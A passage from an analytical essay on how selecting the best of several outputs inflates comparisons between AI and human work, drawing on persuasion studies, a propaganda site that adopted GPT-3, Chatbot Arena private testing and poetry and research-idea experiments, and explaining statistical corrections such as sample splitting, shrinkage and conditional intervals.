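The strongest evidence on current models comes from a study that compared them with progressively stronger human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the two groups of laypeople described earlier, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions.

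The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. In a later round, 43 of them returned after training with a new tool. It let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
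| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Choosing more skilled people halved the AI's lead, and even picking the single best person wouldn't have removed it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader, counting the returning debaters twice. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Their method pulls extreme estimates toward the group average, so luck should not have inflated the highest one much.

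Individual persuaders within a group had a true spread of only about 0.7 points, so the best of 56 debaters should beat the average by about 1.6 points, well short of the AI's 4.6-point lead. Selecting the best human persuader would therefore have changed little in this study.

The AI side also benefited from selection. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to provide plenty of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. That choice relied on other people's answers, so it didn't create a winner's curse. The human side had received comparable help from the tournament and the choice of topics.

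The rules restricted the human side by banning pasting text into the chat, which kept AI-written text out but also stopped people from reusing prepared answers. A campaign could test such answers in advance and give its canvassers the best ones. The study doesn't show how much this would have helped.

A further experiment raises the same question of fairness about length and speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

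The limited AI is the better comparison for testing whether AI argues better in the same number of words. The unlimited version is better for deciding whether to use AI or hire debaters, because a real campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down. A model's ability to write many drafts is a similar advantage. Matching the number of drafts removes it, which is right for comparing the quality of the writing but not for measuring what a user can achieve.

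The AI also outperformed canvassers from the same firm in a test of donations. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked to a canvasser. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations took place in text between strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion in person or between people who trust each other.

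### One propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers can also match how the two sets of texts were selected by taking both from the same publisher. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets with small edits. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them, and some published articles accidentally included parts of the prompts.

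Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets had passed the same final filter, the site operators' decision to publish them. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main points among 880 American participants. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

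The filter was similar but not identical in the two periods. The leaked text suggests that the operators also used AI to score possible source articles, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. They switched sources too, from mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT to mainly Fox News and Russian state media. The study therefore compares the site's whole production method before and after AI, including its choice of stories. It can't isolate the effect of GPT-3's writing, but that matters little to someone who wants to know whether adopting AI made the site's articles on Ukraine less persuasive.

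DC Weekly is a real propaganda operation, and its operators seem to have used AI mainly to publish more articles. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The leaked scores measured how important a story was, and nothing in them suggests that anyone wrote several versions of an article and tested which one persuaded readers most.

### What testing is worth to a campaign

Other organizations do test their material. The 617 American campaign advertisements mentioned earlier were videos that campaigns tested in 146 experiments through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues had access to every Swayable experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results.

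The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and other down-ballot races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, or about half the average effect. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this without changing any conclusion.) By the best-of-n formula, the truly best of five such advertisements would be about 59% more persuasive than the average one.

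Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much the variation in persuasiveness between advertisements is worth to a US Senate campaign. They assumed that each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce and $2.50 per person to test, and that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200. Under these assumptions, a campaign should spend about 10% to 13% of its media budget on producing and testing alternatives. If the advertisements were almost equally persuasive, it should spend nothing on producing and testing alternatives.

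| Media budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

The extra votes are those that remain after accounting for the cost of testing, which leaves the campaign less money for airtime. Larger campaigns gain proportionally more because they can afford more candidate advertisements and larger tests, and because the winning advertisement reaches more people.

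A campaign that acts on the simulation's results will not broadcast its average advertisement, so the average understates its influence. This is the strongest case for reporting a best-of-n result. Cheap text should make selection more attractive. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for each human product idea in a company, and put the cost of one more AI idea at close to zero. Goldstein and colleagues expect AI to let propagandists produce many articles promoting one narrative in different styles and wordings.

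The simulated gains depend on two assumptions. One is that the advertisement that works best in a survey also works best on television. According to the conversion in the errata, effects outside a survey are about a hundredth as large, and the simulation assumes that the differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of this. When they reanalyzed experiments that tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. This suggests that rankings last, but it doesn't show that they carry over from surveys to television.

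The other assumption is that campaigns make their tests large enough. In the 2020 down-ballot races, each advertisement had about 348 viewers. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier for other experiments, the standard error was about 1.3 points, nearly three times the 0.5-point spread in the advertisements' true effects. Choosing the top-scoring advertisement would then bring only about a third of the gain from choosing the one that was truly best. The simulated campaigns avoid this problem by choosing the most profitable test size, so their results show what testing could achieve, which may be more than it achieved in 2020.

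### What a best-of-n claim has to include

A study that claims to show what a capable actor could do with a model must select outputs by a method that actor could use. A well-funded campaign could run a large survey, but cheaper methods are less reliable. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether features such as an advertisement's tone, messenger or emotional appeal predicted its effect, and found hardly any that did so consistently across types of election. Asking a language model to choose may not work well either. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models that judged messages without context barely beat random guessing at identifying the persuasive ones. One model reached about 62% when it could also see the post the message answered. The tests used older models such as Gemini 1.5 and o3, so newer ones may choose better.

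Selection also costs money, and whether it is worth the cost depends on the size of the audience. In the GPT-3 study, choosing one article from three took about 1,170 readings, or 585 people reading two articles each. At Hewitt and colleagues' price of $2.50 per person, that comes to about $1,500 per topic. If 1,000 people then read the chosen article, the real gain of 5.6 points means 56 more people agree with it, at about $26 for each additional person. With 100,000 readers, that falls to 26 cents. This assumes that readers outside the survey respond as strongly as those in it, which is probably optimistic.

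Testing costs also limit how much cheap writing helps. Suppose a human draft costs $50, a model's draft costs nothing, and testing any draft costs $1,000. A budget of $21,000 pays for 20 tested human drafts or 21 tested model drafts, so the model's free drafts raise n by only one.

The result is different if an editor reads the drafts for $2 each. A budget of $520 then covers ten human drafts or 260 model drafts. If true effects have a spread of 7 points and the editor's judgments correlate with them at 0.25, the expected gain is 2.7 points from the human drafts and 5.0 points from the model drafts. A very large n is therefore most realistic when selection is cheap, although cheap selection is usually less accurate.

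A study also has to report n, because readers can't otherwise tell how much of a high score comes from selection. If the true spread is 7 points and selection is perfect, the best of three texts beats the average by about 6 points and the best of 100 by about 18. The count should include the outputs, prompts and models that researchers dropped because of their scores. If they tried ten prompts with three outputs each and kept the best text, n is 30.

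Finally, a propagandist who can pay for testing can also test several human drafts, or test human and AI drafts together. Suppose three human drafts average 47.4%, three GPT-3 drafts average 46.4%, and both sets have a true spread of 7 points. The truly best human draft would be expected to score about 53.3%, and the truly best of all six about 55.8%. Adding the GPT-3 drafts would raise the expected best score by 2.5 points, even though they are worse on average, because there would be three more drafts to choose from. Three more human drafts would raise it slightly more, by about 3.0 points, so the reason to use GPT-3 in this example is that its drafts cost less to write.

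## Where else has selecting outputs changed a comparison?

Before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta privately tested at least 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. The rules let it publish only one version's score. If 27 versions were identical, luck alone would raise the best score by roughly 13 points, enough to pass a few rivals. If they differed as much as researchers assumed in one calculation, the gain would be about 42 points, nearly all of it from real differences between the versions.

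In an early poetry experiment, readers could tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when researchers chose its poems at random, but not when the researchers picked the best ones. In a study of research ideas, an AI's top-ranked ideas scored higher than human experts' ideas before anyone carried them out, but lost that lead afterward. Selection may explain part of the drop.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

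Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, opened in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate Arena Scores, and the gap between two models' scores determines how often each should win. A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. Selecting models by their votes works the same way as selecting persuasive texts by readers' answers.

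In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of about two million votes. These records left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 matchups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The answers pointed to 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for tasks involving images. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

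The Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases, which stops providers from just reporting their highest score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objects that this misses the main problem, which is that a provider can test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest, so the published score is still the highest one.

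### Two identical models, 17 points apart

Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise.

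That is correct. The intervals extend about 21 points either side of each score, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. But a provider that publishes the higher of two scores would gain about 6 points on average from this noise without improving anything, so the overlap doesn't answer the complaint.

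The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, so selection may explain part of the gap.

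### How large is the boost?

Singh and colleagues report a simulated boost of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should produce a larger boost. Under the best-of-n formula, gaining 100 points from ten variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 would require only about 27.

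*Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical note, argues that Singh and colleagues' simulation merely drew random numbers from a bell curve and plotted the highest, so the boost depended entirely on the variance they had chosen. This is a fair criticism of the 100-point figure. Their paper now describes a simulation that generates votes and calculates scores from them, so that figure may be left over from an earlier version. The spread between the variants' true scores is still an assumption, though.

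The Arena simulated identical submissions and found "negligible" differences between their scores. In its public reply, it estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 18 points for the same case, but uses an approximation that runs high. The exact multiplier for the best of 50 is 2.25 instead of their 2.80, which lowers the figure to 14 points. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck can raise the best score, but even 11 points is hardly negligible on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

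The next table applies the exact multipliers to identical variants. It uses the appendix's standard error, which is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Identical variants tested | Boost with 1,000 votes each | Boost with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

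A company preparing a release would normally test different versions, not copies. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues consider variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 27 such variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner's measured score would be about 42 points above the average. Using the same method as for the GPT-3 articles, we can estimate that about 38 of those points would be real and 4 would be luck. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its versions differed. The Aya-Vision-32B pair is compatible with a standard deviation of 20 points or more, but a single pair is weak evidence.

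### Does a real difference make the comparison fair?

The Arena argues in its note that luck is a problem but real differences between variants are not, since a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. This is right for the winner's own score. If voters truly prefer one variant by 38 points, publishing that variant's score doesn't exaggerate how much they like it.

The comparison between companies is still uneven when one tests 27 versions and another tests one, because only the first can choose among its results. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models with several private attempts and found that it came out ahead of a stronger family with one attempt. A reader who wants to know which company has the better model available might accept this result, but it doesn't show which company usually builds better models.

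LMArena replies that any provider can test as many variants as it likes, if the site has capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Cohere had tested nine models in 2025, including image models. Still, Cohere says it learned only in November 2024 that some providers were testing several variants, and Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. The Arena promised to say explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, but only after the criticism appeared. Permission to test multiple variants does little for providers that don't know about it or have only one model to submit.

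Winning votes on the Arena may also be a poor guide to how well a model does in other uses. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version "customized" to "optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the unoptimized model performed significantly worse when Meta submitted it. More votes on the customized version would have measured its popularity more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how good the released model was.

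To test a related concern, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy that got 70% of its training examples from the Arena won 49.9% of comparisons with a rival on a set of Arena prompts, while the copy with no Arena data won 23.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was slightly lower with the Arena data, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. The Arena objects that this experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it can't show how much a model would gain in real votes. That objection is reasonable, but the two results suggest that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving in general.

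### Do fresh votes remove the bias?

LMArena argues that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because new users keep voting. A score based only on the new votes would be free of the winner's curse. But if the site adds them to the old votes, the inflation from early luck fades slowly.

Suppose a model won its private test with 3,000 votes and a score that was 13 points too high. After 2,000 fresh votes, the old votes make up three-fifths of the total, and the combined score is about 8 points too high on average. Reducing the error to 1.3 points would take 27,000 fresh votes. The part of the gain that reflects a better model would remain however many people voted.

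The Arena has since changed its rules, mostly by adding warnings. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for scores when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a "preliminary" label replaced it. The new label applied to every model that had first appeared anonymously, however many variants the provider had tested.

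Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the label but requires only "enough" fresh votes. It also lets the site list a model after 1,000 votes, though typically after more, whereas the 2025 policy generally required 3,000. With this lower minimum, luck could add 22 points to the first published score of the best of 27 identical variants, up from 13. The label warns readers about this boost but doesn't give the number of variants the provider tested.

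Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures, such as a limit of three variants at a time and permanent publication of every private score. Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither. Arena still lets providers test multiple variants and shares the private results only with them.

Arena can exclude old votes from a model's score. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena updated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026 to count only votes from July 1 onward. The entry gives no reason, so the change may have been unrelated to private testing. Counting only votes cast after each model's release would immediately remove the luck from private tests, but scores would be less precise at first.

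### Leaderboards with fixed questions

Luck can inflate the top score even when nobody hides any variants. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with public results for 173 models. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the tasks and ranked the models again, and estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high.

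That error is small, but the top models' scores on this test are very close. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. When a model narrowly takes first place, its lead may therefore be due mostly to a favorable set of questions.

Hidden variants make this harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how many there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before luck might explain a published lead. That number depends on how similar the variants are. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing 27 of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing 27 unrelated models.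 In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. On Chatbot Arena, different people vote on different prompts for each variant, so the errors in the variants' scores should be closer to independent.

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their answers to fixed questions. Under one of Yang and Chen's assumptions about similarity, the top model's lead on an older version could still be distinguished from noise if there were eight hidden variants, but not if there were 27. Hidden selection was a minor issue for most of that leaderboard, however, because 391 of the 394 leads by one model over a neighbor from another provider were too small to distinguish from noise even if nobody had tested any extra variants.

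### Poems drawn at random and poems picked by hand

Köbis and Mossink (2021) compared selected and unselected texts from the same model. In two experiments with 830 people, they gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening lines of human poems and had it write its own versions. They either took one of these at random or picked the best, and showed it alongside a human poem. Readers earned money for identifying which was which. They could tell the poems apart when the GPT-2 poem was chosen at random, but not reliably when it was the best one.

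The researchers chose the poems before the test, so the winner's curse doesn't affect this result. Having a person pick out the good poems was enough for GPT-2's work to pass as human, at least among these readers. The human poems were selected too, since the second experiment used published work by professionals such as Maya Angelou, which had already met a demanding standard.

The paper's title, as given in Victoria Heath's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), refers to evidence that people "cannot differentiate" AI-generated from human-written poetry. It leaves out that this result depended on someone picking the poems. People in the experiments could tell the difference when nobody had. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written Chinese poetry, describes the finding more accurately, as a difficulty in identifying poems that involved human intervention.

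With a later model, selection was no longer necessary for readers to mistake AI poems for human ones. Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten well-known poets and used the first five it wrote for each. In their first experiment, 1,634 people judged whether a person or AI had written each of ten poems and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They attributed the AI poems to a person more often than the real poets' poems. In a second experiment, readers also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

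The two papers used different models, prompts and tests, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of selection. Köbis and Mossink's own comparison does that better, because it changed only how the poems were chosen. Porter and Machery showed that a stronger model's poems could fool non-expert readers without hand-picking, whereas GPT-2's poems had needed it.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that had gone through a poetry workshop. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of the model's poems and three by established poets, all drawn at random. They labeled the model's poems human 52% of the time and the poets' work 54%. With 150 judgments of each kind, the confidence intervals are about 16 points wide, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

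Selecting the best AI poems may affect how much people enjoy them, even when people can't tell them from human poems. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a study of Japanese haiku in which readers couldn't distinguish human poems from AI ones, but gave the highest beauty ratings to AI haiku with human intervention, above AI haiku without it. If the intervention consisted of choosing the better poems, the higher ratings are another effect of selection. A test of authorship would not have shown this effect, because readers were already guessing.

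### Research ideas on paper and in practice

In the study of research ideas mentioned earlier, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave their AI system far more attempts than the human experts. For each of seven topics in language technology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 4,000 short ideas, and about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The model then compared ideas in pairs, and the researchers used the ones it ranked highest. Each of 49 human experts submitted one idea and, on average, placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the submitted ideas were only slightly better than the experts' usual work.

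Other experts, who did not know who had written each proposal, rated the AI's proposals 0.94 points higher than the human ones for novelty, on a ten-point scale. They had played no part in ranking the ideas, so the ranking created no winner's curse. But this difference is between an AI's best ideas and fairly typical human ones.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked in practice in a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned AI or human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a four-page paper. Blind reviewers then scored the papers. Compared with the original reviews, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas moved ahead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet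 dates from 2024, so neither result is a good guide to the ideas of current models.

Regression toward the mean could explain part of the fall, most obviously if the researchers had chosen ideas for the follow-up because their first reviews were good. Even if they ignored those reviews, the AI's overall lead could still have been partly luck, and a striking lead is more likely to prompt a follow-up.

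A rough calculation suggests that this kind of luck was a minor factor. Suppose the lead of 0.94 points had a standard error of 0.3, and the true leads in such comparisons vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reliability is then about 0.74, and the expected true lead is about 0.7 points. If new reviewers scored the same proposals, we would therefore expect the lead to shrink by about a quarter of a point, but it disappeared entirely when the ideas were carried out.

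Another form of regression could have had a larger effect. Claude ranked the ideas by reading proposals, and the first reviewers also read proposals, so both could have liked an idea that sounded clever but was never going to work. New reviewers don't correct this error, because they see the same promising description, and the problem shows up only when someone carries out the idea.

For example, suppose the AI's rankings have a correlation of 0.4 with reviewers' scores for proposals, but only 0.1 with their scores for finished papers. The top seven of 200 ideas would have ranking scores about 2.2 standard deviations above average. If both kinds of review score have a standard deviation of one point, selection would raise the proposals' average by about 0.9 points and the finished papers' average by only 0.2. The chosen ideas' average score would therefore fall by about 0.7 points when people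 carried them out, even if a typical AI idea lost nothing. The experts' ideas had gone through much weaker selection, so this effect would lower their scores less.

These correlations are invented, and the fall could have a simpler cause. Claude's ideas may generally have sounded better than they were, whether or not anyone picked the best. To test this, researchers could also carry out AI ideas drawn at random from the 200 on each topic. If those fell as much as the top-ranked ones, selection would not be the reason.

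## How can a study measure its best outputs without bias?

The most reliable way to measure a selected text is to test it again on readers whose answers weren't used to choose it. Researchers who can't afford a second survey can choose the text with half of their existing readers and measure it with the other half, or estimate how much of the winning score was luck and subtract it. In the GPT-3 study, splitting the readers this way would probably have given about 51.7% agreement instead of 52.7%.

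The study covered only six topics, with three outputs on each. This is a larger source of uncertainty, and none of these methods addresses it. If we treat those outputs as a sample of what GPT-3 could have written, the margin of error on the 5.3-point lead of its best articles grows from about 3 points to about 10.

### A second test

Testing the selected outputs on a new sample of readers removes the winner's curse. This second survey should also include the human texts, in case the new readers are easier or harder to persuade than the first group.

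The outputs that weren't selected don't need retesting, so the second test can be smaller than the first. Retesting the six selected GPT-3 articles and the six originals with 390 readers each would take 4,680 readings, compared with 16,442 in the original survey.

A lower score in the second test doesn't always mean that the first score was lucky. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, discuss JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The program raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years at the San Jose site but had little effect at the others. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by $1,135.

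Correcting for the winner's curse changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because the site was so far ahead of the second-best site. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the program's effect really differed between San Jose and the new sites, perhaps because San Jose had close ties with local employers. Because a drop in the measured effect can have several causes, a retest of persuasive texts should recruit people in the same way, ask the same questions and follow soon after the first survey.

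### Splitting the readers

Suppose a model writes three texts on one topic and 400 people read each. The researcher randomly divides each text's readers into two halves of 200, A and B, and finds these levels of agreement:

| | Half A | Half B | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Text 2 | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Text 3 | 48% | 51% | 49.5% |

The three texts average 46.5%. Without any correction, the researcher would pick text 3 and report 49.5%, a selection gain of 3 points.

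*Sample splitting* uses half of the readers to choose the best text and the other half to measure it. Text 2 scores highest in half A, at 50%. The researcher ignores that score and reports the 46% that text 2 scored in half B. Luck among the readers in half A can't inflate this figure, but it comes from only 200 people, so its standard error is 3.5 points instead of the 2.5 points that all 400 would give.

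*Cross-fitting* then swaps the roles of the two halves. Half B picks text 3, which scored 48% in half A. The average of 46% and 48% is 47%, so the estimated gain is half a point instead of three. The study now uses every reader's answers both to choose and to measure, but never to measure a text they helped to choose. Averaging the two results also brings the standard error back to about 2.5 points.

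The 47% estimates how well a text does when it is chosen using a survey with 200 readers per text, not how well text 2 or text 3 does alone. If text 3 had scored highest in both halves, cross-fitting would have returned its score among all readers, 49.5%, with no correction. The correction comes only from cases where different texts score highest in the two halves, which happens often when the texts are similarly persuasive and rarely when one is clearly better. Cross-fitting therefore works on average but can be far off on a single topic.

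A study with several topics can repeat the procedure on each and average the results. Goldstein and colleagues shared their data, so anyone could do this for the GPT-3 articles.

### Why half the readers choose less accurately

With fewer readers, a weaker text is more likely to score higher by chance. Suppose one text is truly 4 points better than another. With 400 readers each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the weaker text scores higher 13% of the time. With 200 readers each, the standard error is 5 points and that figure rises to 21%. The expected loss is the 4-point gap times the probability of choosing the weaker text, so it rises from about 0.5 points to 0.8.

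Splitting the readers reduces the real gain less when the texts differ a lot. With the estimated spread of 7 points between GPT-3's articles, halving the readers would lower the real gain from choosing the best of three from 5.6 points to 5.3. With a spread of 1 point, the real gain would be only 0.3 points before the split, and halving the readers would lower it by 27%. If true effects and errors follow bell curves, an equal split never reduces the real gain by more than 29%, because halving the readers multiplies the standard error by √2. In simulations based on JOBSTART, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing a site with half the data lowered the chosen site's effect by over 26%.

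Someone who also wants to publish the best text can avoid this loss by choosing it using data from all the readers, and using cross-fitting only to estimate how well such a choice works. For GPT-3's articles, that estimate would be about 0.3 points too low on average, a smaller error than the 0.7 points that luck added to the original figure.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves each text's score toward the average of all the texts, without splitting the readers into groups. The fraction of the original distance from the average that remains is the reliability, which the researcher has to estimate from the same data.

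In the example, the three scores of 42%, 48% and 49.5% have a variance of 15.75. Sampling error accounts for 2.5², or 6.25, which leaves 9.5 for true differences. The estimated reliability is 9.5/15.75, or 0.6. Text 3 scored 3 points above the average, so its corrected score is 46.5 + 0.6 × 3, or 48.3%.

Shrinking scores toward the average can change which text ranks first, but only if the texts had different numbers of readers. Suppose the average score is 46% and the texts' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. A text that scored 52% with 50 readers shrinks to 46.9%, while one that scored 50% with 400 readers shrinks to 48.4%, so the second is the better choice despite its lower original score.

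The weak point is the estimate of the spread. By the usual formula, the variance of three scores like these is compatible with a true spread from zero to about 25 points. Berman and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy when there are few texts, and that shrinkage can pull a truly outstanding text's score down too far. Pooling all six topics to estimate the spread within a topic would help if the spread is similar on each.

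Standard shrinkage also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. Andrews and colleagues tested it on estimates of how much children from poor families later earned, depending on where they grew up. The true effects didn't quite follow a bell curve, and in simulations based on 50 American areas, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. The same problem could arise in a set of articles if a few miss the point entirely.

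### Bootstrap correction

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the winner's curse inflates the best text's score. They repeatedly draw new samples from the study's readers, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and pick the highest-scoring text in each sample. They then subtract that text's score in the original data from its score in the new sample. The average difference estimates the bias, which they subtract from the winning score in the original data.

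In the example, the bootstrap would estimate a bias of about 1.3 points, lowering text 3 from 49.5% to 48.2%. This is close to the result from shrinkage, and the bootstrap doesn't require the true effects to follow a bell curve.

But the bootstrap treats the measured gaps between texts as if they were the true gaps. Sampling error usually makes similar texts look more different than they are, so the best text stands out more in the bootstrap's simulations than it should, and the correction is too small. For two equally persuasive texts, it removes only about 71% of the bias on average.

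Researchers have developed versions that avoid this, for example by drawing smaller samples or by treating texts as equal when their scores are close. Each version has a setting the researcher must choose, such as the sample size, and Berman and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on it. With very small samples, the correction was too large and made the winner look worse than it was.

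### Intervals that allow for the selection

An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a winner contains the winner's true effect less than 95% of the time. In the JOBSTART simulations, it did so only about 80% of the time. Andrews and colleagues developed intervals that account for the selection.

Their *conditional* interval takes into account that the researcher reported text 3 only because it beat the runner-up, text 2, which scored 48%. The bell curve of possible scores for a winning text 3 is therefore cut off below 48%. The interval contains the true values that would make a winning score of 49.5% unsurprising, given this cutoff. The corrected estimate is 47.5%, the true value at which a winning score is equally likely to fall above or below 49.5%.

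| 95% interval for text 3 | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.6% | 54.4% |
| Conditional | 33.8% | 54.1% |
| Hybrid | 41.7% | 54.3% |

The conditional interval extends far down because text 3 won by only 1.5 points. A much weaker text would usually lose, but if it did win, it would win narrowly, so this narrow win does little to rule out that text 3 is a weak text whose readers happened to be easy to persuade. If text 3 had won by 10 points, the conditional and ordinary intervals would be nearly the same.

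Andrews and colleagues propose the *hybrid* to avoid such long intervals. It first constructs a wide interval that would be valid whichever text won, then applies the conditional method within it. The conditional interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time among the occasions when any given text wins. The hybrid has a weaker guarantee, of at least 95% on average over all possible winners, so it could do worse for one of them.

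Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless there is a particular reason to need the conditional method's stronger guarantee. A study of how well a model's selected texts persuade in general can use the hybrid, but a campaign about to spend its whole budget on text 3 may want the conditional interval. They compared the methods on neighborhoods selected by how well children from poor families later did there. The average estimated benefit was 12.25 percentile points of income before correction, 10.27 with the hybrid and 8.19 with the conditional method. The intervals were on average 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46 points wide, respectively.

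A newer method, from *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives the stronger guarantee with shorter intervals by making the choice slightly random. Every text has some chance of selection, and the chance rises steeply with its score. The runner-up's score is then no longer a sharp cutoff, because text 3 might have won with a slightly lower score or lost with a higher one. In one of the paper's simulations, the older conditional intervals were almost six times as long as the new ones. The researcher sets in advance how much quality to risk by sometimes selecting a lower-scoring text. The draw must happen only once, since repeating it until a favorite text wins would bring back the bias.

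### Matching the correction to the question

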